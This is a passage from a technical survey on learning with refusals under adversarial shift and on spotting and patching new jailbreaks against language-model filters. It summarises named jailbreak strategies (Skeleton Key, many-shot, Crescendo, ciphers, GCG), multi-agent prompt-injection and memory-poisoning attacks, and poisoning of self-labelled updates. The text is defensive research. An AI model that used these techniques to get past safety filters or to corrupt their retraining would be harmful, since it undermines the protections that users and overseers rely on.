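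For example, suppose the true labelling marks one interval on the number line as positive, and every training input is negative. The positive interval must then lie in a gap between neighbouring training inputs. The learner refuses every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. If the positive interval is in a refused gap, the learner makes no errors, and otherwise it makes at most k.

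This approach suits a content filter that checks a day's uploads together, but not a self-driving car, which has to respond to each input as it arrives.

### PQ learning and Rejectron

In PQ learning, P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the test inputs. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h will answer. For every P, every Q and every true labelling in the hypothesis class, the output must satisfy, with high probability,

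(chance of refusing an input from P) + (chance of answering an input from Q wrongly) ≤ ε

The definition limits refusals only on P, because refusing everything may be the only safe choice when Q does not overlap with P. The refusal rate on Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

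1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Each repetition refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs. The true labelling agrees with h on the training inputs, so it is one of the candidates for c. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the search would have found a disagreement large enough to continue.

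Refusals on ordinary inputs are rare because Rejectron never refuses a training input, and new inputs from P resemble the training inputs. With VC dimension d and failure probability p, both the error rate on the test inputs and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs are at most

ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/p) / n

With d = 10, p = 0.05, a million training inputs and a million test inputs, this limit is about 2%. With 10,000 of each, it is about 17%.

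The limit holds even if the attacker knows h, the training data, the true labelling and the algorithm, and can replace any number of test inputs. But the attacker must choose the test inputs before the learner decides which to refuse.

Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, has an error of order d/n, which is much smaller than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some classes. The numbers of training and test inputs must both grow like d/ε², so halving the error limit ε takes four times as much data.

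When a model may refuse to answer, a developer could add correctly labelled images from known attacks to the training inputs, so that the limit on refusals also covers similar images. Unlike in continual training, retaining knowledge of earlier attacks would then serve to reduce refusals, since the limit on wrong answers would already cover attacks that nobody has described. This argument is only approximate, because attackers compute altered images against a particular model, so the images do not come from a fixed distribution.

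### The letter-recognition experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. Half of one test set was ordinary letters. For the other half, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. A separate test set mixed ordinary letters with upper-case ones to represent a natural change.

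The experiments used a simplified, one-round method. It trains a second model to distinguish training images from test images, then refuses the images that this model marks most clearly as test images. At suitable settings, the method had both a low refusal rate on ordinary letters and a low error rate on the test images it answered.

They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse without seeing test inputs. On the mixture with upper-case letters, SelectiveNet refused 45.89% of images and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the attacked mixture, it refused 24.04% and had a published error rate of 76.78%. That rate is too high for the mixture as described, because at most 66% of the answered images could have come from the attacker. The published rate may apply only to the attacker's half of the mixture.

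The attack was easy to recognise in a batch because it was eight pictures copied thousands of times. The experiment confirms that a model without access to the test inputs has no defence against repetition. However, an attack using many different pictures would be a harder test.

### Refusing one input at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the need for a batch. Their model receives a stream of inputs, and each round has three steps:

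1. The attacker either injects any input at all or lets a random input from the clean distribution through. The attacker makes this choice before seeing the clean input.
2. The model answers 0 or 1, or refuses.
3. The model learns the true label, but never finds out whether the attacker injected the input.

Every wrong answer counts against the model, and so does every refusal on a clean input. Refusals on injected inputs do not count against it, and the attacker may inject any number of inputs.

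Learning a threshold between 0 and 1 is an example of how much refusal can help. A learner never makes a mistake if it refuses whenever the thresholds consistent with the labels so far would label an input differently. These thresholds form a gap around the true one, and the learner refuses only inputs in this gap. The i-th clean input can fall into the gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier clean input on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/i. Over a million rounds, the expected number of refusals on clean inputs is therefore at most about 28. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, because their labels are also correct.

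This strategy fails for richer classes. Suppose the classifiers are intervals and every label so far has been negative. Any new input could still lie in a tiny positive interval, so the learner refuses every input it has not seen. To avoid this, a learner must sometimes guess and learn from its mistakes.

Goel and colleagues' method requires the learner to know the clean distribution. For a class of VC dimension d and T rounds, it limits the expected number of mistakes to d² · log T and the expected number of refusals on clean inputs to 6d. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the limits are roughly 1,400 mistakes and 60 refusals. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) later corrected some inaccuracies in the proofs.

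### The weighted shattering potential

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both limits by a factor of about d. Their learner keeps a version space V, as Littlestone's algorithm does. V shatters a group of inputs if its classifiers can label that group in every possible way. Let ρₖ be the probability that V shatters k random clean inputs. The weighted shattering potential combines these probabilities into one measure of how much the learner still does not know:

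Θ(V) = 1 + β · ρ₁ + β² · ρ₂ + … + β^d · ρ_d

The number β sets the balance between mistakes and refusals. For each new input, the learner calculates what Θ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. It refuses if both values are above three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value.

For thresholds, d is 1 and ρ₁ is the probability that a clean input falls into the gap. Suppose β is one million. While the gap is wide, any input inside it splits it into two parts, the smaller of which is at most half of the gap, so the learner answers with the label that would leave the larger part. If that label is wrong, the gap shrinks by at least half. After about 20 mistakes, ρ₁ is below one in a million. Both possible values of Θ soon come close to 1, so the learner starts refusing inputs in the gap, but clean inputs almost never land there.

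The general proof has a similar structure. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and it never falls below 1 because the true classifier always stays in the version space. Every mistake leaves the learner with the smaller of the two values, which is at most three quarters of the previous Θ. Therefore

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

If the learner refuses, the two values add up to more than 1.5 · Θ. Their sum can exceed Θ only because of groups that V still shatters when the new input joins them. Each of these enlarged groups has one more member, so its weight in Θ is β times as large. For this reason, the average excess over clean inputs is at most Θ/β. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the excess is larger than Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds,

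expected clean refusals ≤ 2T / β

With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes (10 × 13.8 / 0.288), and the expected number of refusals on clean inputs is at most two. Raising β to 100 million lowers the limit on expected refusals to 0.02 but raises the limit on mistakes to about 640. These limits hold however many inputs the attacker injects, even if the attacker chooses each one after seeing all the learner's earlier answers.

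### What the bound means for neural networks

With d = 10 million, the same formula allows about 480 million mistakes in a million rounds, which is more mistakes than there are rounds. A smaller β doesn't help, because the limit on refusals is meaningful only if β is above 2, and the limit on mistakes is then at least 38 million. With β = T, the permitted mistakes fall to 1% of the rounds only after about 88 billion inputs.

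The VC dimension of an ordinary neural network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights, and image classifiers often have tens of millions. The bound therefore gives a developer no assurance about such networks, although it does not imply that they would make many mistakes, because it covers the worst possible data. A developer also could not run the algorithm, because calculating the potential typically takes time exponential in d, as Blanchard and colleagues note.

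A developer could freeze a network and apply the method only to a final linear layer. A linear classifier on 512 features has a VC dimension of 513, which would lower the limit to about 24,600 mistakes in a million rounds. But the guarantee would assume that some linear classifier on those features labels every input correctly, including attacked ones. Attacks on deep networks succeed by distorting these features, so the assumption would probably fail.

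### When the clean distribution is unknown

The potential uses probabilities under the clean distribution, which developers do not know exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that a simple estimate of what the 2023 algorithm needs would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d.

The learner cannot safely estimate the probabilities from the stream either, because the attacker may have injected much of it. If the attacker injects many copies of an input whose label the learner already knows, the estimated uncertainty falls towards zero even though the learner has learned nothing new. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by summing weights for the shattered groups in the history without dividing by the history's length.

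*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. In its balanced form, the bound grows like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues later lowered this to √(dT). With d = 10, a million rounds and β chosen to balance the two kinds of error, their formula allows about 21,500 mistakes, compared with 480 when the distribution is known. The limit on clean refusals is of the same order but contains an unspecified constant.

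For some classes, no learner can improve on the √(dT) rate. Edelman and Goel proved this for d = 1, and Blanchard and colleagues extended the proof to larger d. The argument uses a tree with a hidden path from the root, where a point is labeled 1 if it is on the path. With a million rounds, the inputs arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block consists of random children of one point on the path, and only one of that point's roughly 1,000 children is also on the path.

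Until the learner has seen that child, answering "0" for a new child has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Refusing also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error, because only one block is clean and the learner cannot tell which. The expected total is therefore on the order of 1,000 errors, the square root of a million, whatever the learner does.

The √(dT) guarantee covers only attackers who fix all their inputs in advance, but real attackers often adapt to a model's answers. For adaptive attackers, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. With p features, their bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ · (log T)⁵. Even with two features and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Edelman and Goel's bound for linear classifiers on two features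 grows like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive attackers is still open.

### Correct labels and feedback

All these guarantees, like the limit in the live setting, assume that a single classifier in the class correctly labels every input, including the injected ones. Mutually exclusive attacks violate this assumption, and so does a change in what a label means. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images when the law changes between training and use.

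Errors in the best available classifier also weaken the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if this classifier is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and refusal rates both stay below √(η/8). For an η of 2%, this limit is 5%. The limit rises with η, so refusal is least reliable on tasks where models already make many errors.

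Heinzler studied the sequential model with random label errors, but proved guarantees only for thresholds on an interval. The learner can rule out a classifier that disagrees with a single label if labels are always correct, but needs more evidence if they are noisy.

The methods also differ in the feedback they need. Rejectron needs no labels for the test inputs. At least some versions of the sequential learners need no labels for the inputs they refuse. Goel and colleagues showed this for a known clean distribution. Blanchard and colleagues found that when the distribution is unknown, going without these labels adds only a term of order d · (log T)³ to the clean refusals.

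But every sequential learner needs feedback when one of its answers is wrong, as does the live learner that must always answer. For a content filter, someone would have to check the pictures it let through as well as those it refused.

### Refusals as a denial of service

An attacker who cannot make the model answer wrongly may still be able to stop it from answering. In the sequential model, an attacker could inject 900,000 inputs into a stream of a million, and a learner that refused every injected input would have a perfect score. Human reviewers assigned to check every refusal would then have 900,000 cases.

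Letting a model refuse without penalty makes sense in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If it refuses to guess, it waits for the program to reach that point, as it would without guessing. Similarly, when a filter blocks a spammer's picture, only the spammer is harmed. But people in a self-driving car still need the right answer when someone has altered a road sign. Goel and colleagues suggest that the car could hand control to its driver, which is safer than a wrong prediction but still has a downside.

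Under these guarantees, natural changes in the data also count as attacks. If a clinic buys a new scanner, its images may differ from the training data, and a model could refuse all of them without penalty. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusal rates may differ between groups of people, and that the option to refuse may give developers an excuse not to collect representative data.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on every refusal. A wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs a smaller amount α, whether or not an attacker altered the input. Their method looks at all the classifiers that fit the training data and chooses refusals to minimise the worst cost that any of them could imply. With n training inputs, n test inputs and failure probability p, the average cost is at most

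α · (share of altered test inputs) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/p)) / n

Suppose α is 0.1, the attacker alters half of the test inputs, and d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and p = 0.05. The learning term is about 0.0004, but refusals add 0.05. More training data would reduce the learning term but not the refusal term. A developer who knew exactly which inputs the attacker had altered, and refused only those, could achieve the same result. An attacker who can alter more inputs can still raise the refusal term in proportion.

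The guarantees do prevent a more indirect kind of denial, in which injected inputs make the model refuse many clean ones, because the limits on clean refusals hold whatever the attacker sends. In practice, many refused inputs may still disrupt the handling of clean ones if both share reviewers or computing power.

### Faster algorithms since 2023

Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of labelled inputs. This is NP-hard for some very simple classes of classifiers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Developers can use ordinary training instead, as in the letter experiments, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

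*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced an easier task, TDS learning, in which the learner may refuse the whole test set. This led to efficient algorithms for linear classifiers when the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. However, these algorithms may reject the whole test set because of a tiny change in the data, so an attacker might be able to shut the system down with a few strange inputs.

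*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems. For a fixed error level, its PQ algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of input features, while earlier ones took exponential time even for linear classifiers. The learner searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It refuses to answer in the region where this square is largest, since nearly all inputs there must come from the changed part of the data, and then searches again. The paper's TDS learning algorithms accept test sets with moderate change.

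A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractically slow. When the labels contain errors, the running time for linear classifiers is the number of features raised to a power of order 1/ε⁴. If ε is 10%, that power is on the order of 10,000.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended efficient PQ learning to more classes. Its method first trains a classifier. Then, separately for the inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0, it removes regions where test inputs are far more common than training inputs. The table compares running times for a fixed error level, where m is the number of input features.

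| Classifiers | Training inputs | Earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on quadratic polynomials | Random strings of ±1 | Exponential in m | Polynomial in m |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Bell-shaped and similar distributions | None known | Polynomial in m |
| OR-of-ANDs formulas of size s | Random strings of ±1 | m to a power of about √s | m to a power of about (log s)² |

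All of these algorithms assume that the training inputs have a simple, known form. Photographs do not, so the results do not yet provide an efficient method with a guarantee for image classifiers.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some assumption of this kind is probably necessary. It gives a way to turn any efficient TDS algorithm that works for all distributions into an efficient PQ algorithm. When a TDS learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between the training and test inputs. The method uses this difference to build a weak test for single inputs, and combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions. The PQ learner refuses to answer in regions that contain almost only test inputs. In each of the other regions, either it uses a classifier that the TDS learner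 has accepted, or test inputs are so rare that its errors can be ignored.

PQ learning without assumptions about the distribution was already known to be hard for linear classifiers, so TDS learning must be hard for them too. An efficient algorithm for either would solve a long-standing open problem about learning OR-of-ANDs formulas.

Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can avoid this barrier if, before seeing the test set, it can ask for the label of any input it chooses. It can then PQ-learn linear classifiers efficiently for every pair of distributions. For images, people would have to label artificial pictures, many of which might not show anything recognisable.

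## Recognising a new attack after deployment and learning from it

Refusing a suspicious input can prevent one mistake, but it teaches the model nothing about the attack. Continual robust training teaches the model to resist each new attack, but it assumes the developer already has the attack's formula and can run it on labelled training images.

Without the formula, a developer sees only the inputs that reach the deployed model. The developer has to notice the attack, find correct labels, learn from a few examples, release an update in time and keep planted data out of that update. Much of the evidence on these steps comes from filters for language models, which check each prompt before a chatbot answers it and block jailbreaks. Like image classifiers, these filters sort inputs into classes while attackers try to fool them, but jailbreaks rarely have an explicit limit such as 8/255 on the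 change to each pixel.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company's chatbot receives a million harmless prompts a day. Someone posts a jailbreak that disguises forbidden requests as crossword clues, and the company's filter lets it through. The jailbreak succeeds 100 times on the first day, and the number doubles every day as people share it.

| Step | Delay | Successful attacks during the step | Total so far |
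|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 2 days | 300 | 300 |
| Label examples | 1 day | 400 | 700 |
| Check the examples for planted data | 6 hours | 200 | 900 |
| Generate similar examples and retrain | 6 hours | 200 | 1,100 |
| Test and release the new filter | 12 hours | 400 | 1,500 |

The update takes effect after four days and 1,500 successful attacks. If the company had known the formula from the start, it would have needed only the last two steps. These take 18 hours, during which the jailbreak would have succeeded 75 times.

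Saving a day at any step would lower the total from 1,500 successful attacks to 700, because it always removes the last and busiest day. The grace period in the definition of continual adaptive robustness would begin only when the company noticed the attack, so the first 300 successes would not count against it.

### Noticing the attack

A filter that never changes gets worse as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, for *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They trained a language model with three billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

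The detector cannot report this decline itself, because it treats every jailbreak it misses as a harmless prompt. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. If the answer is harmless, the check ends there.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
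3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small chatbot.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

Swapping in other harmful requests while keeping the surrounding text distinguishes general-purpose jailbreaks from one-off failures. A chatbot may answer one harmful question because its training was imperfect, but the same text won't necessarily get it to answer nine others.

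The monitor flagged 1% of harmless prompts and 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. A detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week did better on these jailbreaks, which were all written by people. They then tested both methods on two attacks that were not in the collection, GCG and AutoDAN, which automatically search for text that makes a chatbot comply. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each method caught.

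| Attack | Attack prompts tested | Monitor | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 79% | 14% |

The monitor has a large advantage on these attacks, but a 1% false alarm rate is a serious problem when almost all prompts are harmless. In the crossword incident, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the monitor caught 79% of the successful crossword prompts, it would flag 158 of them on day 2, or about one in every 64 alarms. Those 158 would be hard to notice in the daily total, since the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from day to day by chance.

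Someone would therefore have to read the flagged prompts. A reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen alarms a day would see about two crossword prompts in the first two days, so a two-day delay is plausible.

### Unknown attacks on groups of language models

A detector can also flag an input that matches none of the attacks it has been trained to recognise. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect groups of language models, called agents, that solve tasks by exchanging messages. An attacker who controls one agent, or the data it reads, can mislead the others.

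The detector computes a logit f for each known class of attack and combines the logits into an energy score:

E = −log( exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_C) )

A high logit for any known class makes the energy very negative. With two classes and logits of 20 and 3, the energy is about −20, below the published threshold of −15, so the detector reports a known attack. With logits of 8 and 3, the energy is about −8, above the threshold, so the detector reports an unknown attack. Other scores measure how far the agents' messages depart from normal behaviour.

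Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of use. The first 30 rounds had a stable set of attacks, the next 40 introduced a new variant every five rounds, and the last 30 added four categories that they describe as unseen. Their system detected 61.8% of the attacks in these categories. A simpler detector that also kept learning caught 19.3%, and the detector it was based on, which stopped learning after round 30, caught 3.1%. Without the energy score, their system detected no attacks in the new categories.

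The system also raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless agents in the last 30 rounds, compared with 3.5% without the energy score. If false alarms were independent, a group of five harmless agents would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm per round.

Under the paper's rule, an attack counts as new only if both its mechanism and its wording differ from everything in training. The four categories vary in how well they meet this rule.

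| Category | How the researchers made it | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Had a language model paraphrase known injections, with no words in common with the training triggers | Mainly the wording |
| Tool misuse | Wrote 50 templates with a security researcher, aimed at parameters absent from training | The target |
| Memory poisoning | Flooded the agents' memory with misleading text, where earlier attacks had planted single entries | The mechanism |
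| Other task domains | Moved attacks on code-writing agents to question answering and tool use | The setting |

Detection was highest for memory flooding, at 71.5%, and lowest for the attacks from another domain, at 52.2%. However, one of the paper's case studies describes an attacker flooding the agents' memory between rounds 55 and 61, before the supposedly unseen attacks began. Another describes a new tool side-channel attack at round 45. If these cases come from the main simulation, the system had already trained on attacks similar to two of the four categories.

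The 61.8% therefore mostly measures detection of new versions of familiar attacks. Even for these, the system missed nearly four in ten.

### Finding correct labels

Training an image classifier on an altered picture requires knowing what the picture originally showed, but a deployed system usually receives only the altered version. Dai and colleagues (2024) suggest using a detector to pick out likely attacks for people to label, or a generative model to reconstruct the original image. They warn that an attacker may be able to fool these tools too.

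A jailbreak filter needs only a yes-or-no label for each prompt, but reading every prompt is still impractical. At one minute per prompt, checking the 10,158 alarms on day 2 of the crossword incident would take 169 hours. A random sample of 500 would take a little over eight hours but contain only about eight crossword prompts, which is enough only if the filter can learn from that few examples.

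Piet and colleagues tested a way to update a jailbreak detector without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and they trained the next detector on these labelled prompts and the earlier data. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught at false alarm rates of 0.1% (left column) and 0.3% (right column) on harmless prompts.

| Updates | Human labels for the first month | Human labels for the first week |
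|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7 | 97.3 |

When the detector started with a month of human labels, its own labels worked as well as new human ones. When it started with only a week, self-labelling recovered less than half of the possible gain. At a false alarm rate of 1%, self-labelling caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without any updates.

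The type of model also mattered. When Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a final classification layer, human labels raised detection from 96.4% to 99.9%, but self-labelling lowered it to 95.6%. Training each week on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also did slightly worse than no updates, so confident labels on ordinary examples seem to stabilise the updates.

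Self-labelling works when a new jailbreak resembles old ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise most examples. The collection makes this more likely because about 3,000 of its jailbreaks reuse just 76 texts from a jailbreak-sharing website, roughly 40 times each, with a different harmful request each time. Piet and colleagues chose each day's texts at random, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. Most jailbreaks in a typical week therefore used texts that the detector could have seen before.

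Retraining could instead teach the detector to treat a completely new attack as harmless. The retrained detector recognised only 12% of all GCG prompts, including those that failed against the chatbot. If these prompts had arrived in the weekly data, the detector would have labelled 88% of them harmless, and the next detector would have been trained on those labels. The separate monitor could correct some of the wrong labels because it doesn't rely on the detector's output.

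### Learning from a few examples

A handful of labelled prompts can be enough if a language model can write more like them. In *Rapid Response*, an early test of this, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used six jailbreak strategies. For each, they gave another language model one successful example and asked it to summarise the method and write similar prompts for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, then fine-tuned a filter on the results and on harmless prompts. They set the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged.

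Across three chatbots, the new filter reduced the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6%. In tests the paper calls out-of-distribution, the reduction was 93.6%. The table shows how these tests differed from the examples the filter had learned from.

| Strategy | Training examples | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites a prompt until it works | Also translates words, misspells them and inserts random characters |
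| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | The prompt also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | The prompt contains more of them |
| Crescendo | A conversation moves gradually towards a forbidden topic | The user's messages are also encoded |
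| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | The request is in Morse code |

Every test uses a variant of a strategy that the filter has already seen. Adding more examples to a many-shot prompt resembles raising the strength of an image attack, and encoding a Crescendo conversation combines two known techniques. The fifteenfold reduction therefore shows that the filter can handle modified versions of known jailbreaks, but the tests do not show whether it would stop a seventh strategy that it had not seen.

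Much of the filter's success comes from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the same filter only on copies of the observed examples, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the generated examples.

Another defence used the examples to write text patterns and blocked any prompt that matched one. It also achieved a more than fifteenfold reduction for the original strategies after one example of each, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants, so fine-tuning apparently taught the filter something more general than particular phrases.

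With the same improvement factors, the crossword filter would cut the 1,600 successes expected on day 5 to about six if people kept using the original jailbreak, or about 100 if everyone switched to a variant. This assumes that the crossword jailbreak is as easy for the filter to learn as the six jailbreaks in the experiment.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could identify harmful answers after sending them to users. Their results therefore cover only the period after the company has noticed the attack and found correctly labelled examples, which in the crossword incident happened three days in.

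### Updating in time

Developers can update a separate filter much faster than the chatbot it protects. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large chatbot is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Their detector was small enough to retrain every week.

How often the detector needed retraining depended on the quality of its starting data. A detector that started with a month of human labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of the collection, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, whether it retrained on its own labels weekly or monthly. A detector that started with one week of human labels caught 97.3% over the whole period with weekly updates and 95.6% with monthly ones, at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Updating it every two months did not improve on the original detector, which caught 95.5%.

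These averages can hide a jailbreak that spreads quickly. If the crossword jailbreak appeared just after a weekly update and its successes kept doubling, it would succeed 12,700 times before the next update. A company could avoid this wait by starting an update whenever it noticed a new attack.

Zhang and colleagues use a related system that updates in every round but learns faster when messages start to look more like attacks. In one case, a new tool attack appeared at round 45 and the system roughly tripled its learning rate. Its overall defence success rate fell from 88.5% to 86.2%, then returned to 88.5% by round 50. Across the simulation, recovery took five to eight rounds after each new variant.

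In the simulation, Zhang and colleagues' method compares each prediction with the correct label in every round, but a real system may not have those labels so soon. The simulated recovery therefore leaves out delays like the day of labelling in the crossword incident. The overall success rate includes familiar attacks, so its small drop doesn't measure how often the new attack succeeded before the system learned it.

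Peng and colleagues suggest shortening the earlier delays by paying people who report new jailbreaks and by preparing automated ways to test and release updates. This helps most if the people who discover jailbreaks are mainly well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of attackers.

Fast updates are a poor defence when one answer can cause serious harm. They work better if an attacker needs many exchanges with the chatbot, or first tries a new jailbreak on minor requests, such as making it repeat a swear word. The developer then has a chance to respond before the worst outcome.

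### Keeping poisoned data out

An attacker who knows that a system learns from its inputs can send inputs meant only to damage the next update, an attack called poisoning. In the crossword incident, an attacker might submit thousands of harmful prompts that the current filter would label as harmless. A self-labelling filter would then learn to let similar prompts through. The attacker could also send harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so that the next filter blocks ordinary users.

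*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses which kinds of poisoning a continually updated model can withstand. In its setting, batches of labelled data arrive one after another, and an attacker who knows the model can alter some batches before training. The model learns from each batch while a penalty keeps its weights close to their previous values. A defence succeeds if, as the number of batches grows, the model's error approaches that of the best single model for all of them.

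The result depends on how many batches the attacker alters, how large each change can be, and whether the changes shift the data in a consistent direction or only add noise that averages to zero.

| Batches poisoned | Limit on each change | Type of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Grows more slowly than the number of batches | Shift | No general guarantee |
| A constant share | Grows at least as fast as the number of batches | Shift or noise | No general guarantee |
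| A fixed number | Grows at least as fast as the number of batches | Shift or noise | Guarantee with a check on each update |
| A constant share | Grows more slowly than the number of batches | Noise | Guarantee with a suitable penalty |

These differences matter even for a simple average. Suppose clean batches have an average value of 0, and the model estimates that average from all the batches so far. If an attacker adds 1 to every tenth batch, the estimate settles at 0.1 however many batches arrive. If the attacker adds 1 to only three batches, the error is 0.003 after 1,000 batches and keeps shrinking. Noise in every tenth batch also cancels out over time, unless it grows too quickly for averaging to remove it.

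A developer may not be able to identify and reject the shifted batches. If clean batches naturally vary by more than 1, a batch with a value of 1 could be either clean or poisoned. Hu and Duan describe the same difficulty in their general setting, where frequent malicious shifts can look exactly like legitimate changes in the data.

Rare but very large changes are easier to spot. However, a sudden jump in the model's weights may mean that the newest batch is poisoned, or that it is clean and correcting the effect of earlier poison. Hu and Duan's check compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. A suspicious result must then come from one of the last two batches, and the developer can reject the update.

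The two negative results mean that guarantees fail for some problems, not that every poisoning attack succeeds. They apply only to methods that use a penalty of this kind. The paper's experiments include methods that replay stored examples for comparison, but its theory does not cover them.

*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) describes how poisoned data in one update can also hinder a model's learning in a later one. The 12-hour test before release in the crossword incident could miss such damage, because the new filter might still work normally on every test prompt.

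### When ordinary inputs change

New behaviour by ordinary users can look like the start of an attack. Suppose a newspaper runs a crossword competition on day 3 of the incident, and 20,000 people ask the chatbot for help. A detector that flagged every unusual prompt would raise 20,000 false alarms, and the day's 400 successful attacks would be hard to find among them. A filter that had learned to associate crosswords with jailbreaks might block all the requests for help with the competition.

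Piet and colleagues' monitor should handle this case better, because an ordinary crossword prompt would neither produce a harmful answer nor get the model to comply with ten harmful requests. It still made other mistakes, because the moderation tool sometimes flagged harmless answers to prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

Zhang and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of change by updating their system's attack detectors about ten times as fast as its description of normal behaviour. In one case study, ordinary agents received two new tools in the same round that an attacker began flooding their memory. The system's false alarm rate stayed at or below 4.1%, while the simpler continual detector's rose to 18.3%. In the full simulation, removing the component that tracks normal behaviour raised the false alarm rate in the last 30 rounds from 4.8% to 14.5%.

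In the case study, a separate language model probably did more than the slow updates to keep false alarms low. It scored how normal the messages looked, giving an average of 0.87 to the ordinary agents and 0.19 to the attacker. The updates move the centre of the system's "normal" region a small fraction of the way towards the latest behaviour in each round. The highest fraction reported is 0.00038, so even seven rounds at that rate would move the centre less than 0.3% of the way.

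Dai and colleagues (2024) warn that if nobody attacks for a long time, a model that keeps updating on unaltered inputs may lose the robustness it had at deployment. A developer therefore has to keep training the model on old attacks even in quiet periods. This preserves its existing robustness but doesn't help the developer distinguish a new attack from a harmless change in inputs, such as a crossword jailbreak from a crossword competition.

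### Filters in commercial use

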